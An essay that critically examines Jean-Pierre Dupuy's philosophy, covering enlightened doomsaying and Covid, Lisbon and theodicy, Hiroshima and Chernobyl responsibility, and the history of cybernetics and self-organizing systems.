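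Agamben was wrong about the facts, and his mistake fits Dupuy's account of people who can't believe in a disaster that has already begun nearby. Comte-Sponville made a different kind of claim, since he could accept every figure and still think that lockdowns sacrificed too much. Dupuy answers him that people have to be alive to enjoy anything else they value. That is true, but it doesn't settle how many months of school a child should lose to lower an old man's risk of dying.

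Dupuy also objected to the argument that the low death toll showed the measures were unnecessary. On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if nobody took precautions. The government ordered a lockdown a week later. By early June the country had recorded about 40,000 deaths, and critics began to cite the 510,000 estimate as a failed prediction, even though the country had taken precautions.

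As with the millennium bug, comparing neighbours that acted differently helps to show what a quiet outcome proves. Norway closed its schools and many businesses in March, while Sweden kept its primary schools and restaurants open. By the end of June Sweden had recorded more than 500 Covid deaths per million people and Norway fewer than 50, so Norway's quiet spring didn't show that the virus was harmless. The comparison doesn't prove that every measure was justified. Swedes also changed their behaviour without orders, and over the three years to the end of 2022 Sweden's excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe.

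The French government's hesitation supports Dupuy's diagnosis. On 12 March President Macron announced that schools would close, but he let municipal elections go ahead on the 15th, then ordered a national lockdown from the 17th. Officials who knew how fast the virus was spreading still sent millions to the polls. It is less clear that they needed a new metaphysics to act on what they knew. Italian hospitals had been filling up for three weeks, and the British warning that helped change policy was an ordinary conditional forecast of what would happen if people carried on as before.

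## From Lisbon to Hiroshima: catastrophes without authors

A virus comes from nature, but governments help determine how many people it kills. Dupuy had considered a similar mixture of natural and human causes after 26 December 2004, when an earthquake off Sumatra set off a tsunami that killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean. When asked to comment, he at first said he had nothing to say, because enlightened doomsaying concerned catastrophes for which people were responsible. *"Mourning for the Future", or the Cartography of Apocalypse* (Afanasov, 2020) quotes this admission from *A Short Treatise on the Metaphysics of Tsunamis* (2005), which Dupuy then wrote. Dupuy's book describes how Europeans came to blame themselves for natural disasters, and how people later came to speak of the worst human crimes as if they were natural disasters.

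### Who was to blame for Lisbon?

Philosophers distinguish natural evil, such as suffering from earthquakes and disease, from moral evil, which people choose to do. Both are a problem for anyone who believes in a good and all-powerful God, since such a God could apparently prevent them. A theodicy is an attempt to justify God despite these evils. Augustine answered that God allows moral evil because he made people free, and for centuries Christians explained illness and accidents as just punishment for sin. Around 1700 the French Protestant Pierre Bayle mocked the gift of freedom, saying that the easiest way to ruin an enemy is to give him a present that will destroy him.

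The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz tried to rescue the argument in 1710. He said God had infinitely many possible worlds to choose from. Since nothing exists without a sufficient reason, God could not choose arbitrarily, and since God is good, he chose the best. This world must therefore be the best possible one, and it contains evil because removing that evil would make the whole worse.

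On 1 November 1755 an earthquake, a tsunami and fires destroyed most of Lisbon, where many people were in church for All Saints' Day. Marques (2005), in *The Paths of Providence*, puts the dead at 10,000 to 15,000, in a city of about 275,000. Voltaire published a poem against the optimists a few months later. He asked what crime the crushed children had committed, whether London and Paris were less sinful, and why the world would have been worse if Lisbon had survived. He also thought optimism encouraged fatalism, because people who live in the best possible world can't hope for a better one.

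Jean-Jacques Rousseau replied in August 1756 with *Rousseau's Letter to Voltaire Regarding the Poem on the Lisbon Earthquake*, which defends God by pointing out that people, not nature, had packed together twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys. If the residents had lived further apart in lower buildings, they would have fled at the first shock, and perhaps nobody would have died. Many had stayed to save their clothes, papers or money. In *Émile* (1762), Rousseau told man to stop looking for the author of evil, because he was that author. Rousseau thus turned much of natural evil into moral evil and moved the blame from God to human beings.

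Some of the letter's other arguments are poor, such as the claim that some of the dead had escaped worse misfortunes. But its point about the houses was good, and both Marques and *Rousseau on Hazard and Habitability* (2022) treat it as a beginning of the social study of disasters. Beliefs about who was responsible had practical consequences. In Lisbon a Jesuit preacher, Gabriel Malagrida, condemned people for building shelters and recommended processions and penitence instead. The chief minister, later the Marquis of Pombal, banished Malagrida and had engineers rebuild the city with timber frames inside the walls to make them more flexible.

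Dupuy thinks Rousseau's view still prevails in the West. After the 2004 tsunami, many commentators blamed hotels, fish farms and towns for destroying the reefs and mangroves that might have slowed the wave. Researchers have since disputed how much the mangroves helped, because the villages behind them were often also on higher ground. The lack of a warning system around the Indian Ocean is better evidence for Rousseau's view. Countries around the Pacific had shared tsunami warnings for decades, and the wave took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, where it killed more than 30,000 people.

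Dupuy also sees a danger in blaming ourselves for everything. People who believe they are, in his words, "the sole cause" of what will happen to them may conclude that they can also save themselves, and carry on with even more confidence in their own power.

### Murderers without wickedness

The killings at Auschwitz and Hiroshima were moral evils on any definition, but Hannah Arendt's report on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann cast doubt on the assumption that wicked people must be behind such evils. Eichmann was the SS officer who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. Arendt had expected a monster, but he struck her as a man who spoke in clichés and never thought about his work from the victims' point of view. She called this thoughtlessness.

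Eichmann now looks like a poor example of the thoughtlessness Arendt described. The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth studied the interviews he gave in Argentina in the 1950s, in which he defended the genocide and regretted that it had been incomplete. Arendt's description may fit many of the clerks and railway workers better. She never suggested that thoughtlessness made Eichmann innocent, and she agreed with the court that he should hang.

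When Günther Anders visited Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1958, he found that the survivors never mentioned who had dropped the bombs and talked about the event as if it had been an earthquake or a tsunami. The title of Dupuy's *A Paradise Inhabited by Murderers Deprived of Wickedness* (2021) comes from the diary Anders kept there. Anders thought people could now do far more harm than they could imagine, so they could kill on a huge scale without hating their victims, who might not hate them either.

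Dupuy calls this way of speaking the naturalization of evil, and finds it again in the word "Shoah", which he says means a natural disaster, in particular a tidal wave. But the Hebrew word means ruin or devastation, and only sometimes a storm. The survivors' silence may also have had other causes, since the American occupation authorities had censored writing about the bombs for several years. Some survivors did name a culprit. Five went to court in 1955, and in 1963 a Tokyo court found that the United States had broken international law but awarded them no compensation.

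In 1959 Anders began writing to Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had flown ahead to Hiroshima and reported that the weather was good enough for the attack. After the war Eatherly committed a series of minor crimes and spent long periods in a psychiatric hospital. Anders believed Eatherly was trying to get himself punished for an act that other people admired. He told Eatherly that modern people can become "guiltlessly guilty" because, like screws in a machine, they can contribute to something terrible without being able to picture the result. For Anders, Eatherly was the opposite of Eichmann, who claimed to have been only a small part of the machine. In 1964 the American journalist William Bradford Huie argued that the story of Eatherly's remorse was largely a myth. If Huie was right, Eatherly was a poor example for Anders to choose, but it still makes sense to ask how guilty someone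 is who only reported on the weather.

Eatherly's superiors were in a different position. In 1945 the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had Kyoto removed from the list of targets, partly because of its importance to Japanese culture. Officials who could spare one city were also responsible for choosing another. Dupuy draws on the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who also held President Truman responsible. In 1956 she opposed his honorary Oxford degree because she considered him a murderer. According to Afanasov, Dupuy follows her in asking how the bombing would differ morally from a decision to exterminate the people of two German cities to end the war sooner.

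Dupuy even writes in the 2021 essay that the evil of Hiroshima came from an intention to do evil, which fits badly with a title about murderers without wickedness. He can hold both views if "wickedness" means hatred, since Truman intended to destroy a city but needn't have hated anyone in it. In that case, though, we can infer very little from the absence of hatred about whether a catastrophe had an author.

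### Harm from good intentions

Dupuy thinks industrial disasters go a step further, because the people who cause them are trying to do good. He relies on Illich's criticism of institutions that defeat their own purpose, which Illich called counterproductivity. Illich's best-known example, from 1974, is the car, and his calculation resembles Dupuy's for French drivers. Illich estimated that a typical American man gave 1,600 hours a year to his car, including the time he spent driving it, parking it and earning the money to pay for it, and that he covered 7,500 miles:

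7,500 miles / 1,600 hours ≈ 4.7 miles per hour

The estimate of 1,600 hours seems too high. Driving 7,500 miles at 25 miles per hour takes 300 hours. The other 1,300 hours, about two thirds of a full-time working year, would go mainly to paying for the car. If the driver needed only 400 hours for that, his overall speed would be about 11 miles per hour. That's still no faster than a bicycle, so a weaker version of Illich's claim holds.

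People can produce a bad result without wanting it. A family buys a car to save time. As more families do so, shops and employers move further out, until people without cars can't easily reach them and people with cars drive further than before. Everyone has helped to create the distances, but each family experiences them as something imposed from outside. Dupuy compares the rush towards catastrophe to other collective processes that escape the control of the people who create them.

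Dupuy extends the argument to nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency exists to promote "peace, health and prosperity throughout the world", and Dupuy bets that its officials are competent and honest. That worries him more than villainy would, because honest people can't understand why anyone criticises them. In *A catástrofe de Chernobyl vinte anos depois* (Dupuy, 2007), he says that the supreme danger comes from technically competent people who don't reflect on what they say and allow, which is close to what Arendt called thoughtlessness.

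### Counting the dead of Chernobyl

Dupuy travelled to Ukraine for a summer university on the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986, and published his journal of the visit in 2006, subtitled "Journal of an angry man". He was angry mainly about how experts had counted the dead. In *悪意なき殺人者と憎悪なき被害者の住む楽園* (Dupuy, 2011), a lecture he gave in Tokyo three months after the Fukushima accident, he notes that serious estimates ranged from 40 to 400,000 deaths.

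Doctors could attribute the deaths of the first rescuers to radiation with certainty. For everyone else, experts had to use a model, because the clean-up workers and evacuees had scattered across the Soviet Union and nobody had followed their health properly. The usual model assumes that the risk of a fatal cancer is proportional to the dose, however small:

expected deaths = people × average dose × risk per unit of dose

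Suppose that ten million people each receive one thousandth of a sievert, the unit of radiation dose, and that the risk of death is 5% per sievert. The model then predicts

10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 500 deaths

But if 20% of people die of cancer anyway, there will be about two million other cancer deaths in the same population. Chance alone would typically move that total up or down by more than 1,000, so even perfect records wouldn't reveal the extra 500.

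The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected countries, announced in 2005 that radiation from the accident would kill up to 4,000 people. Dupuy points out that the Forum had applied its model for estimating deaths only to the 600,000 most exposed people and gave no figure for the millions who received smaller doses. Many readers took this to mean that none of those millions would die. Applying the same model to everyone would have predicted tens of thousands of deaths. Dupuy says the Forum's experts left these deaths out of their count because nobody could identify the individual victims.

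He supports this with *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to ignore an effect just because it is too small to notice. In one example, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference any one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause agony. By the same reasoning, an extra risk of one in 20,000 matters when ten million people bear it.

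Dupuy goes too far when he concludes that scientific assessment can't be separated from ethics here. Whether tiny doses kill in proportion to their size is an unsettled question of biology, because cells can repair some damage. For this reason, the United Nations committee on radiation has advised against multiplying very low doses by very large populations. The Forum could have acknowledged this doubt by publishing a range that included zero. Dupuy is also wrong to call these deaths "virtual". If the proportional model is right, they are as real as the deaths of the first rescuers, even though nobody will ever know which cancers the accident caused.

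Officials have sometimes gone much further than the Forum. La Vie des idées (2022) reports that in 2020 the Russian state news agency TASS acknowledged only about a hundred fatal cancers among the most exposed clean-up workers, and no other consequences for the population. In late 2021 the leader of the governing party's group in the French National Assembly said on television that nuclear power had never killed anyone.

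### The people who decided

The obvious objection to Dupuy is that talk of evil without authors protects the people who made the decisions. Before the Chernobyl disaster, Soviet specialists had learned from a 1983 test on another reactor that lowering the control rods could briefly increase power instead of reducing it. They didn't fix the fault in time or properly warn the operators. The courts later imprisoned the plant's managers, but nobody tried the designers. At Fukushima, the operating company calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant. Its executives asked for more study and hadn't built stronger defences when a wave of about that height arrived in 2011. These people probably meant no harm, but they had specific warnings and chose how to respond.

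The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz makes a broader version of this objection in *L'Apocalypse joyeuse* (2012). Barthe's *Aux risques du passé* (2012) explains that Fressoz wants to refute the sociologists Ulrich Beck and Anthony Giddens, who thought modern societies had only recently become aware of the risks they create. Fressoz finds that people in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries knew about many industrial dangers and argued over them, and that governments found ways to go ahead regardless. In France, neighbours of a polluting workshop could once ask the police to close it. Under a decree of 1810, the state authorised factories in advance, and neighbours could usually obtain only money for the damage. Near Marseille, soda works released acid fumes that burned the surrounding crops, and the owners paid compensation and carried on.

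This contradicts Dupuy's claim in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* that previous generations "did not know what they were doing". In Contretemps, Fressoz mentions naturalists around 1800 who feared that clearing forests would irreversibly damage the climate and threaten civilization. They were wrong about how the climate would change, since they expected the polar ice to grow. The chemical fumes are stronger evidence, because anyone near the factories could see the dead plants.

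Fressoz also doubts that catastrophes teach people much. *The Lessons of Disasters* (Fressoz, 2011) criticises the hopes that followed Fukushima. Dupuy shared some of those hopes, since he told his Tokyo audience that the accident might end the West's faith in nuclear power. Germany did close its reactors, but in 2023 more than twenty governments, including Japan's, promised to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050.

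Climate researchers have made the question of authorship more precise. In 2014 the American researcher Richard Heede traced 63% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to the products of 90 fossil fuel and cement companies, some of them state-owned. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, but the company publicly questioned the science for years afterward. Customers burned most of the fuel, however, so Heede's figures don't show that the producers alone were responsible for the emissions.

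Dupuy can reasonably reply that the people in charge make decisions but aren't malicious. If one oil executive resigned out of conscience, the board would appoint another, and if one company stopped drilling, its competitors would sell more. Fressoz's history supports him in part, because the officials who drafted the 1810 decree were pursuing prosperity and legal certainty. Dupuy can also say that a search for villains encourages everyone else to feel innocent. Such disasters are clearly hard to fit into the usual categories of guilt. Japanese courts acquitted the Fukushima executives of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 2025.

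But those categories aren't as powerless as Dupuy claims, because the law punishes recklessness and negligence even when nobody meant to cause harm, and it can make a company pay for damage without proof of intent. People who drafted a decree can also repeal it, which is a more definite task than changing how everyone thinks about time. Dupuy's assumption that officials are honest is useful for testing the system at its best, but it's a poor guide to any particular disaster, where investigators have to find out who knew what.

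Dupuy's own reasoning about Chernobyl also makes it easier to assign responsibility. He insists that the accident caused deaths even though nobody can trace a particular cancer to it. By the same reasoning, a company that sold 3% of the fuel behind global warming shares responsibility for the harm, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to its oil.

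## The Macy conferences: cybernetics as the origin of cognitive science

Dupuy was interested in processes without authors long before he went to Chernobyl. In the 1980s he began to study the founders of cybernetics, who hoped to explain thinking as a process with no thinker in charge. They worked out much of their subject at ten conferences in the United States between 1946 and 1953. Dupuy's history of the group, *Aux origines des sciences cognitives* (1994), grew out of a study he published in 1985. MIT Press reissued the English version in 2009 as *On the Origins of Cognitive Science*.

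The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a New York charity that supported medical research, paid for the conferences. Its officers worried that specialists no longer understood one another, so they invited small groups to discuss unfinished work and later published transcripts. A meeting on hypnosis and conditioned reflexes in May 1942 led to the cybernetics series. The anthropologist Margaret Mead recalled being so excited at that meeting that she didn't notice she had broken a tooth until it was over.

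Warren McCulloch, an American psychiatrist and neurophysiologist, chaired all ten conferences. The first, in March 1946, included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann, Mead, her husband and fellow anthropologist Gregory Bateson, and the young logician Walter Pitts. Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory, came later and demonstrated a mechanical rat that learned its way through a maze. Because of how its memory worked, the rat sometimes repeated the same loop endlessly, which looked rather like a neurosis. The group took the name "cybernetics" from the title of Wiener's 1948 book. Wiener had coined the word from the Greek for "steersman".

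### Two papers from 1943

The participants started from two papers published during the war. One was *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, which Mead called "the first great paper on cybernetics", according to Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*. In it, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make purpose a respectable scientific idea. Scientists had distrusted it because a future goal seems to pull present behaviour towards it. The three men replied that purposeful behaviour needs only negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the movement as it happens.

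Suppose a man reaches for a glass, and each correction moves his hand by k times its remaining distance d from the glass. Then

new distance = (1 − k) × d

If k is 0.5 and he starts 8 cm away, the distance shrinks to 4, 2 and 1 cm. If k is 2.5, he overshoots by 12 cm, then swings back 18 cm too far, then 27. Rosenblueth and his colleagues compared this kind of failure to the tremor of patients with a damaged cerebellum, whose hands swing more widely as they bring a glass to their lips. (The forecasts of nuclear risk swung for the same reason when governments overreacted to them.)

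Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had come to the idea while trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the predictor was not a success, but the theory behind it applied to both nerves and guns. McCulloch explained in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that energy didn't matter to the analysis: "It was information that went around the circuit."

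McCulloch and Pitts wrote the other paper. Pitts had run away from home by the age of fifteen and attended philosophy lectures in Chicago without enrolling, according to *The McCulloch-Pitts Neuron (1943)*. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, began from the observation that a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, much as a proposition is either true or false. Their formal neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 2, it computes "and":

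| First input | Second input | Total | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

With a threshold of 1, the same neuron computes "or". But no single neuron of this kind can compute "exactly one of the two", whatever its weights a and b and its threshold t. It would have to fire for either input alone, so a and b would each be at least t. It would also have to stay silent with no input, so t would be positive. Then a + b would be at least 2t, which is more than t, and the neuron would also fire when both inputs were on. A net can compute it by having an "and" neuron switch off an "or" neuron. One can build a net for any statement made from "and", "or" and "not" by connecting neurons in this way.

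McCulloch and Pitts also considered nets with loops, in which a signal can keep circulating after its cause has gone and so serve as memory. They claimed that a net with an unlimited tape to write on could compute anything computable by a Turing machine, the abstract computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing had described in 1936. The tape is essential because a finite net has only a finite number of states and therefore a limited memory.

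### A poorly loved parent

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers, neuroscientists and researchers in artificial intelligence. Histories of the field usually begin in the mid-1950s with people who had seen electronic computers and thought the mind might be a program. In *The Mechanization of the Mind*, Dupuy (2000) calls cybernetics "a poorly loved parent". He argues that cognitive scientists took from it their central idea, that thinking is computation carried out by a physical mechanism, and then behaved as if cybernetics had never existed.

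Dupuy's case depends on the order of events, which Havelange (1995) sets out in *Jean-Pierre Dupuy, Aux origines des sciences cognitives*. First, logicians in the 1930s showed that a machine could carry out any exact procedure for reasoning. Then McCulloch and Pitts described the brain as such a machine. The general-purpose computer came last, and von Neumann drew on McCulloch and Pitts's formal neurons when he described its design in 1945. McCulloch had therefore compared the brain to a logical machine while that machine still existed only on paper.

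This part of Dupuy's argument is convincing. It is less clear how thoroughly cognitive scientists disowned cybernetics. Havelange reports Dupuy's complaint that connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units, left McCulloch out of their history. But a standard 1988 collection of connectionist papers, edited by James Anderson and Edward Rosenfeld, reprints the 1943 paper as its second selection, right after one by William James. Seymour Papert, a leading figure in artificial intelligence at MIT, wrote the introduction to McCulloch's collected essays in 1965. McCulloch and Bigelow also visited the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field of artificial intelligence got its name.

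In the review *The Mechanization of the Mind*, Di Paolo (2001) praises Dupuy's book for exposing several myths but finds that it never fully explains why cybernetics was so unpopular with its successors. In *On the Origins of Cognitive Science*, Seager (2011) takes Dupuy's answer to be the cyberneticians' arrogance and their repeated failure to solve any real problem. He quotes Dupuy's remark that they saw psychology "above all as a territory to be conquered".

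The American historian Ronald Kline offers a different explanation in *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), which traces how the word's reputation changed. Wiener's book sold far better than expected, and enthusiasts soon applied "cybernetics" to almost anything. The promoters of Dianetics, the forerunner of Scientology, used Wiener's name until he objected. Serious researchers had good reason to choose a different label. John McCarthy, who organised the Dartmouth workshop with three colleagues, later said he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid association with cybernetics. He thought cybernetics was misguided in concentrating on feedback, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

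McCarthy's account supports Dupuy's claim that the break was deliberate. But it also shows that McCarthy was rejecting Wiener's ideas about feedback, whereas Dupuy considers McCulloch's logic the part of cybernetics that is the real ancestor of cognitive science. McCarthy could reject feedback and keep the logic without much inconsistency.

Dupuy may also have left out one of the sources of cognitive science. *Modeling Cognition*, an article on his book in a Brazilian journal, adds Shannon's mathematical theory of information. Shannon measured a message only by how many possibilities it rules out, not by its meaning. A message that picks one of eight equally likely options carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whatever it is about. This allowed scientists to describe brains and machines as the same kind of communication system, a step the article presents as decisive for artificial intelligence. But Di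 Paolo notes that participants at the conferences often confused Shannon's sense of information with the everyday one.

### Making the human mechanical

Dupuy believes that the cyberneticians wanted to show that a human being had been a mechanism all along, which he calls the mechanization of the mind. In Metanexus' *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, he imagines one of them answering a lady in the manner of Molière: "you pride yourself so on thinking. And yet, you are only a machine!" In his view they had no wish to raise the machine to the level of a human being, so their question differed from the one people usually ask about such research, which is whether a machine will ever think.

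Dupuy develops the point against the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who considered cybernetics the final stage of Western metaphysics. Heidegger blamed humanism for the technology that humanists feared, arguing that modern philosophers had put man in God's place as the foundation of everything else. The world then became raw material for human purposes, which in his view led naturally to a science that calculates in order to control.

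Dupuy thinks Heidegger was only half right to see cybernetics as the triumph of the human subject, since French thinkers under Heidegger's influence used it to attack that subject. Dupuy's best example is the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Freud had supposed that patients who repeatedly put themselves in situations that hurt them had an unconscious wish for death. Lacan translated Freud's term for this behavior, the compulsion to repeat, as an "automatism" of repetition. On this reading, a mechanism produces the repetition, without anybody inside the patient wanting the suffering.

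Dupuy concludes that cybernetics raised humanity as maker and lowered it as the thing made. The scientist who treats the mind as an artefact claims an enormous new power, since he may one day redesign it, but he also reduces the human mind to a thing. Dupuy thinks this leaves people without the means to control their new power. They need a stronger will and conscience to decide what not to do, but according to the theory that gave them this power, will and conscience are appearances produced by a blind mechanism.

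The seesaw describes a real tension well, but the last step doesn't follow. A pocket calculator is a blind mechanism, and its answer to 7 + 5 is still correct. Likewise, even if neurons produce a surgeon's judgement that she shouldn't operate, the judgement and her reasons for it may still be good. Teaching a child to read also changes a mind without treating the child as a thing. Dupuy's worry is stronger as a prediction that people who think of others as machines will feel free to alter them without asking. That may happen, but Wiener is a counterexample. He described people as feedback systems, yet in 1947 he publicly refused to give his work to a maker of guided missiles, and in 1950 he wrote a book against using human beings as parts of a machine.

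Dupuy had sounded less troubled in 1994, when he wrote that a mind without a subject was perhaps the most significant contribution of cybernetics to philosophy. As Havelange reconstructs his argument, societies and genes often look as if they want things, although they aren't subjects, so human beings may also look like subjects without being subjects. She replies that something can have some features of a subject without having others. A cell can have a history of its own without being conscious, and an institution can decline without having a will. Since these features can occur separately, we can't infer anything about people from the fact that a gene lacks all of them. Her reply seems right, and it also helps the later Dupuy, who says he wants to defend the human person.

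### Encounters that went badly

Dupuy judges that cybernetics failed because its leaders, even though they had the mathematics they needed, missed most of the important chances to engage with other fields, including biology, phenomenology, the human sciences and the study of complex systems.

Phenomenology, which Edmund Husserl founded around 1900, is the philosophical study of experience as people live it. Its central concept is intentionality, the fact that thoughts are about something. A child can be afraid of a ghost even though there are no ghosts. Husserl treated the ghost as part of the child's experience, which one can describe without asking whether the ghost exists. Dupuy says that two American philosophers, Roderick Chisholm and W. V. Quine, misread this idea and made intentionality a feature of sentences about mental states, so that cognitive scientists inherited a philosophy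 of language instead of the philosophy of mind they needed.

That may explain something about cognitive science, but it can't explain much about the conferences, because Chisholm and Quine published their main work on the subject after they ended. The speaker closest to being a phenomenologist was probably Wolfgang Köhler, a German psychologist whose teacher, like Husserl, had studied with Franz Brentano.

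Köhler was a founder of Gestalt psychology, which holds that people perceive wholes, such as a melody, and don't assemble them from separate sensations. He spoke at the fourth conference in 1947 and met McCulloch and von Neumann again in 1948 at the Hixon Symposium in California. McCulloch and von Neumann thought of the brain as a set of tiny switches. Köhler thought that when someone sees a square, electrical currents spread across the brain in a pattern with a structure similar to the square's. Di Paolo considers Köhler's theory a dead end but says that many of his criticisms were justified, such as that the cyberneticians couldn't account for how people see colour. In 1951 the American psychologist Karl Lashley and two colleagues put gold foil and gold pins in monkeys' brains to disrupt any such currents, and the monkeys still recognised shapes.

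The two sides met at least twice and disagreed about something testable, and Köhler turned out to be mistaken on the main point, so it seems wrong to call this a missed encounter. Chance also played a part. Kurt Lewin, the Gestalt psychologist in the original group, died in February 1947, after only two conferences.

The critics at the Hixon Symposium had a better argument about the brain's own activity. A formal neuron does nothing until a signal arrives, but Lashley pointed out that real nerve cells are always active and that a stimulus only modifies this activity. The embryologist Paul Weiss added that the nervous system's own structure determines which patterns are possible. Di Paolo notes the irony that many people now associate these ideas with cybernetics, when in 1948 they were objections to it.

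Dupuy's strongest example is the reception of W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who spoke at the ninth conference in March 1952. Ashby had built the homeostat, a machine with four connected units, each with a needle that had to stay within certain limits. When a needle went too far, a switch in that unit jumped to another of its 25 settings, chosen at random. The machine repeated this until all four needles were steady, without representing the problem or working out an answer. It could therefore recover even if somebody reversed one of its wires.

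Di Paolo says the other cyberneticians suspected a trick, because they expected a purposeful machine to contain some kind of reasoning. He compares this to looking for a car's speed under the bonnet, when speed is something the whole car does on a road. Ashby's lesson was that intelligence may be similar. Dupuy dates both the end of early cybernetics and the start of second-order cybernetics, which studies self-organizing systems, to this meeting.

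The audience had some reason for doubt, though. Four switches with 25 settings each have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and the homeostat had to find only one of the many stable ones. Ten such switches have about 95 trillion. As machines grow toward the size of a brain, random search soon becomes hopeless unless their parts can settle separately.

### Other histories of the same people

Dupuy presents these failures as a history of ideas that develop by their own logic. Steve Heims, a physicist who became a historian, told the story through its participants in *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), which Dupuy calls indispensable in the Metanexus essay. Heims concentrated on the social scientists and on the early Cold War, when research on class or political power could damage a career. The foundation's officers hoped to improve the world through mental health and favoured people who explained society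 through individual psychology. If Heims is right, the encounter between cybernetics and the human sciences went badly partly because of who was invited, a problem that better philosophy would not have fixed.

Havelange doubts that cybernetics failed. By 1995 biologists were treating genes as formal codes, economists were using game theory throughout their field, and cognitive scientists were describing minds without subjects. Dupuy attributes these aims to cybernetics, and all of them were flourishing. Bateson also applied the idea of feedback to the study of families, and family therapists have used it ever since. Dupuy mentions family therapy mainly to mock it as almost the only discipline that still held cybernetic meetings at the end of the century.

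Pickering disagrees with Dupuy about what cybernetics was. In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) he writes about Ashby and other British researchers, several of whom worked in psychiatry. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built small electric "tortoises" in the late 1940s that moved towards a light and steered around obstacles, using only two valves in place of brain cells. Pickering argues that these researchers saw the brain mainly as an organ for acting and adapting in a world nobody fully understands, and only secondarily as one for reasoning. If he is right, "thinking is computation" is the central idea of McCulloch's group, not of cybernetics as a whole. Dupuy says little about the British, as Di Paolo also observes.

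Pickering's history also weakens Heidegger's and Dupuy's use of cybernetics. He sees the British machines as an alternative to the wish for mastery, because their builders expected the world to surprise them. Dupuy could accept much of this, since he too prefers what came after Ashby's visit. But then the title "cybernetics is an antihumanism" is too broad for an essay mostly about one American group and its readers in Paris.

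## Self-organizing systems: how a whole escapes its parts

In a 1948 lecture on automata at the Hixon Symposium, von Neumann cast doubt on McCulloch's approach. McCulloch and Pitts had shown that a net of formal neurons can produce any behaviour that we can describe completely in a finite number of words. Von Neumann asked whether we could describe the most complex human behaviour that way. As Dupuy and Grinbaum retell the argument, we can say exactly what it takes to recognise the same triangle in two drawings of different sizes. But people also notice that a cloud looks like a camel, and nobody has a complete definition of visual resemblance. The simplest description of that ability may be a wiring diagram of the brain that has it. Saying that a net could do the same would then tell us very little, because we couldn't specify the task without describing the net.

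Von Neumann also asked how a machine could build another at least as complicated as itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it stamps out, so one might expect each generation of machines to be simpler than the last. His solution was a machine that contains instructions for building all of itself. One part of the machine follows the instructions, and another copies them for the offspring. Biologists later found that cells use their DNA in the same two ways. If a copying error changes the instructions for some inessential part, the offspring pass the change on, and later machines may become more complex. Von Neumann conjectured that organization can only decline below a certain threshold of complexity, but can grow above it.

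According to Dupuy and Grinbaum, he supposed that at the same threshold an object becomes simpler than any description of what it does. He expected the builders of automata to end up as helpless before their machines as people are before complex natural phenomena. But the two thresholds needn't coincide. A programmer can write a few lines of code that print an exact copy of themselves, and anybody can describe what that code does in a sentence.

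Builders may still be able to control a machine they can't predict. In the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, squares on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. No general method exists for predicting whether a starting pattern will die out, but the player can stop the game at any time.

### Order without a programmer

Some cyberneticians denied that a system could organize itself. Lavallée (1992), in *Penser l'autonomie, penser la connaissance*, reports that Ashby set out to prove self-organization logically impossible, since it would require a program that programs itself. A rule for changing a machine's other rules is also part of the machine, and that rule doesn't change.

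Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna who had edited the transcripts of the Macy conferences, accepted part of this. In *Sur les systèmes auto-organisateurs et leurs environnements*, the French version of a 1959 talk, he tells a conference on self-organizing systems that no such systems exist. He meant that a system can become more orderly only by drawing energy and order from its surroundings. But the surroundings don't have to supply instructions. If someone shakes a box of small magnetic cubes at random, the cubes join into a structure that nobody designed. Von Foerster called this order from noise. The structure also depends on the magnets, because they determine which cubes can stick together.

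The French biologist Henri Atlan developed the idea in the 1970s. Suppose a cell holds a message that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, together with a copy. If the copying is perfect, an observer who inspects both learns 1 bit. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, the observer learns

1 + H(0.1) ≈ 1 + 0.47 = 1.47 bits

where H(0.1) is the uncertainty about whether an error occurred. The error damages communication inside the cell, because the copy now carries only 0.53 bits about the original. But it increases the variety that an observer finds in the whole. Something similar happens when a cell accidentally duplicates a gene and one of the copies mutates. The genes that let people tell red from green arose in this way.

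However, Atlan's measure can't distinguish useful novelty from rubbish. It reaches its maximum of 2 bits when the copy is wrong half the time and carries no information about the original. In evolution, noise supplies the variety, but natural selection determines which errors survive, so noise is only part of the explanation.

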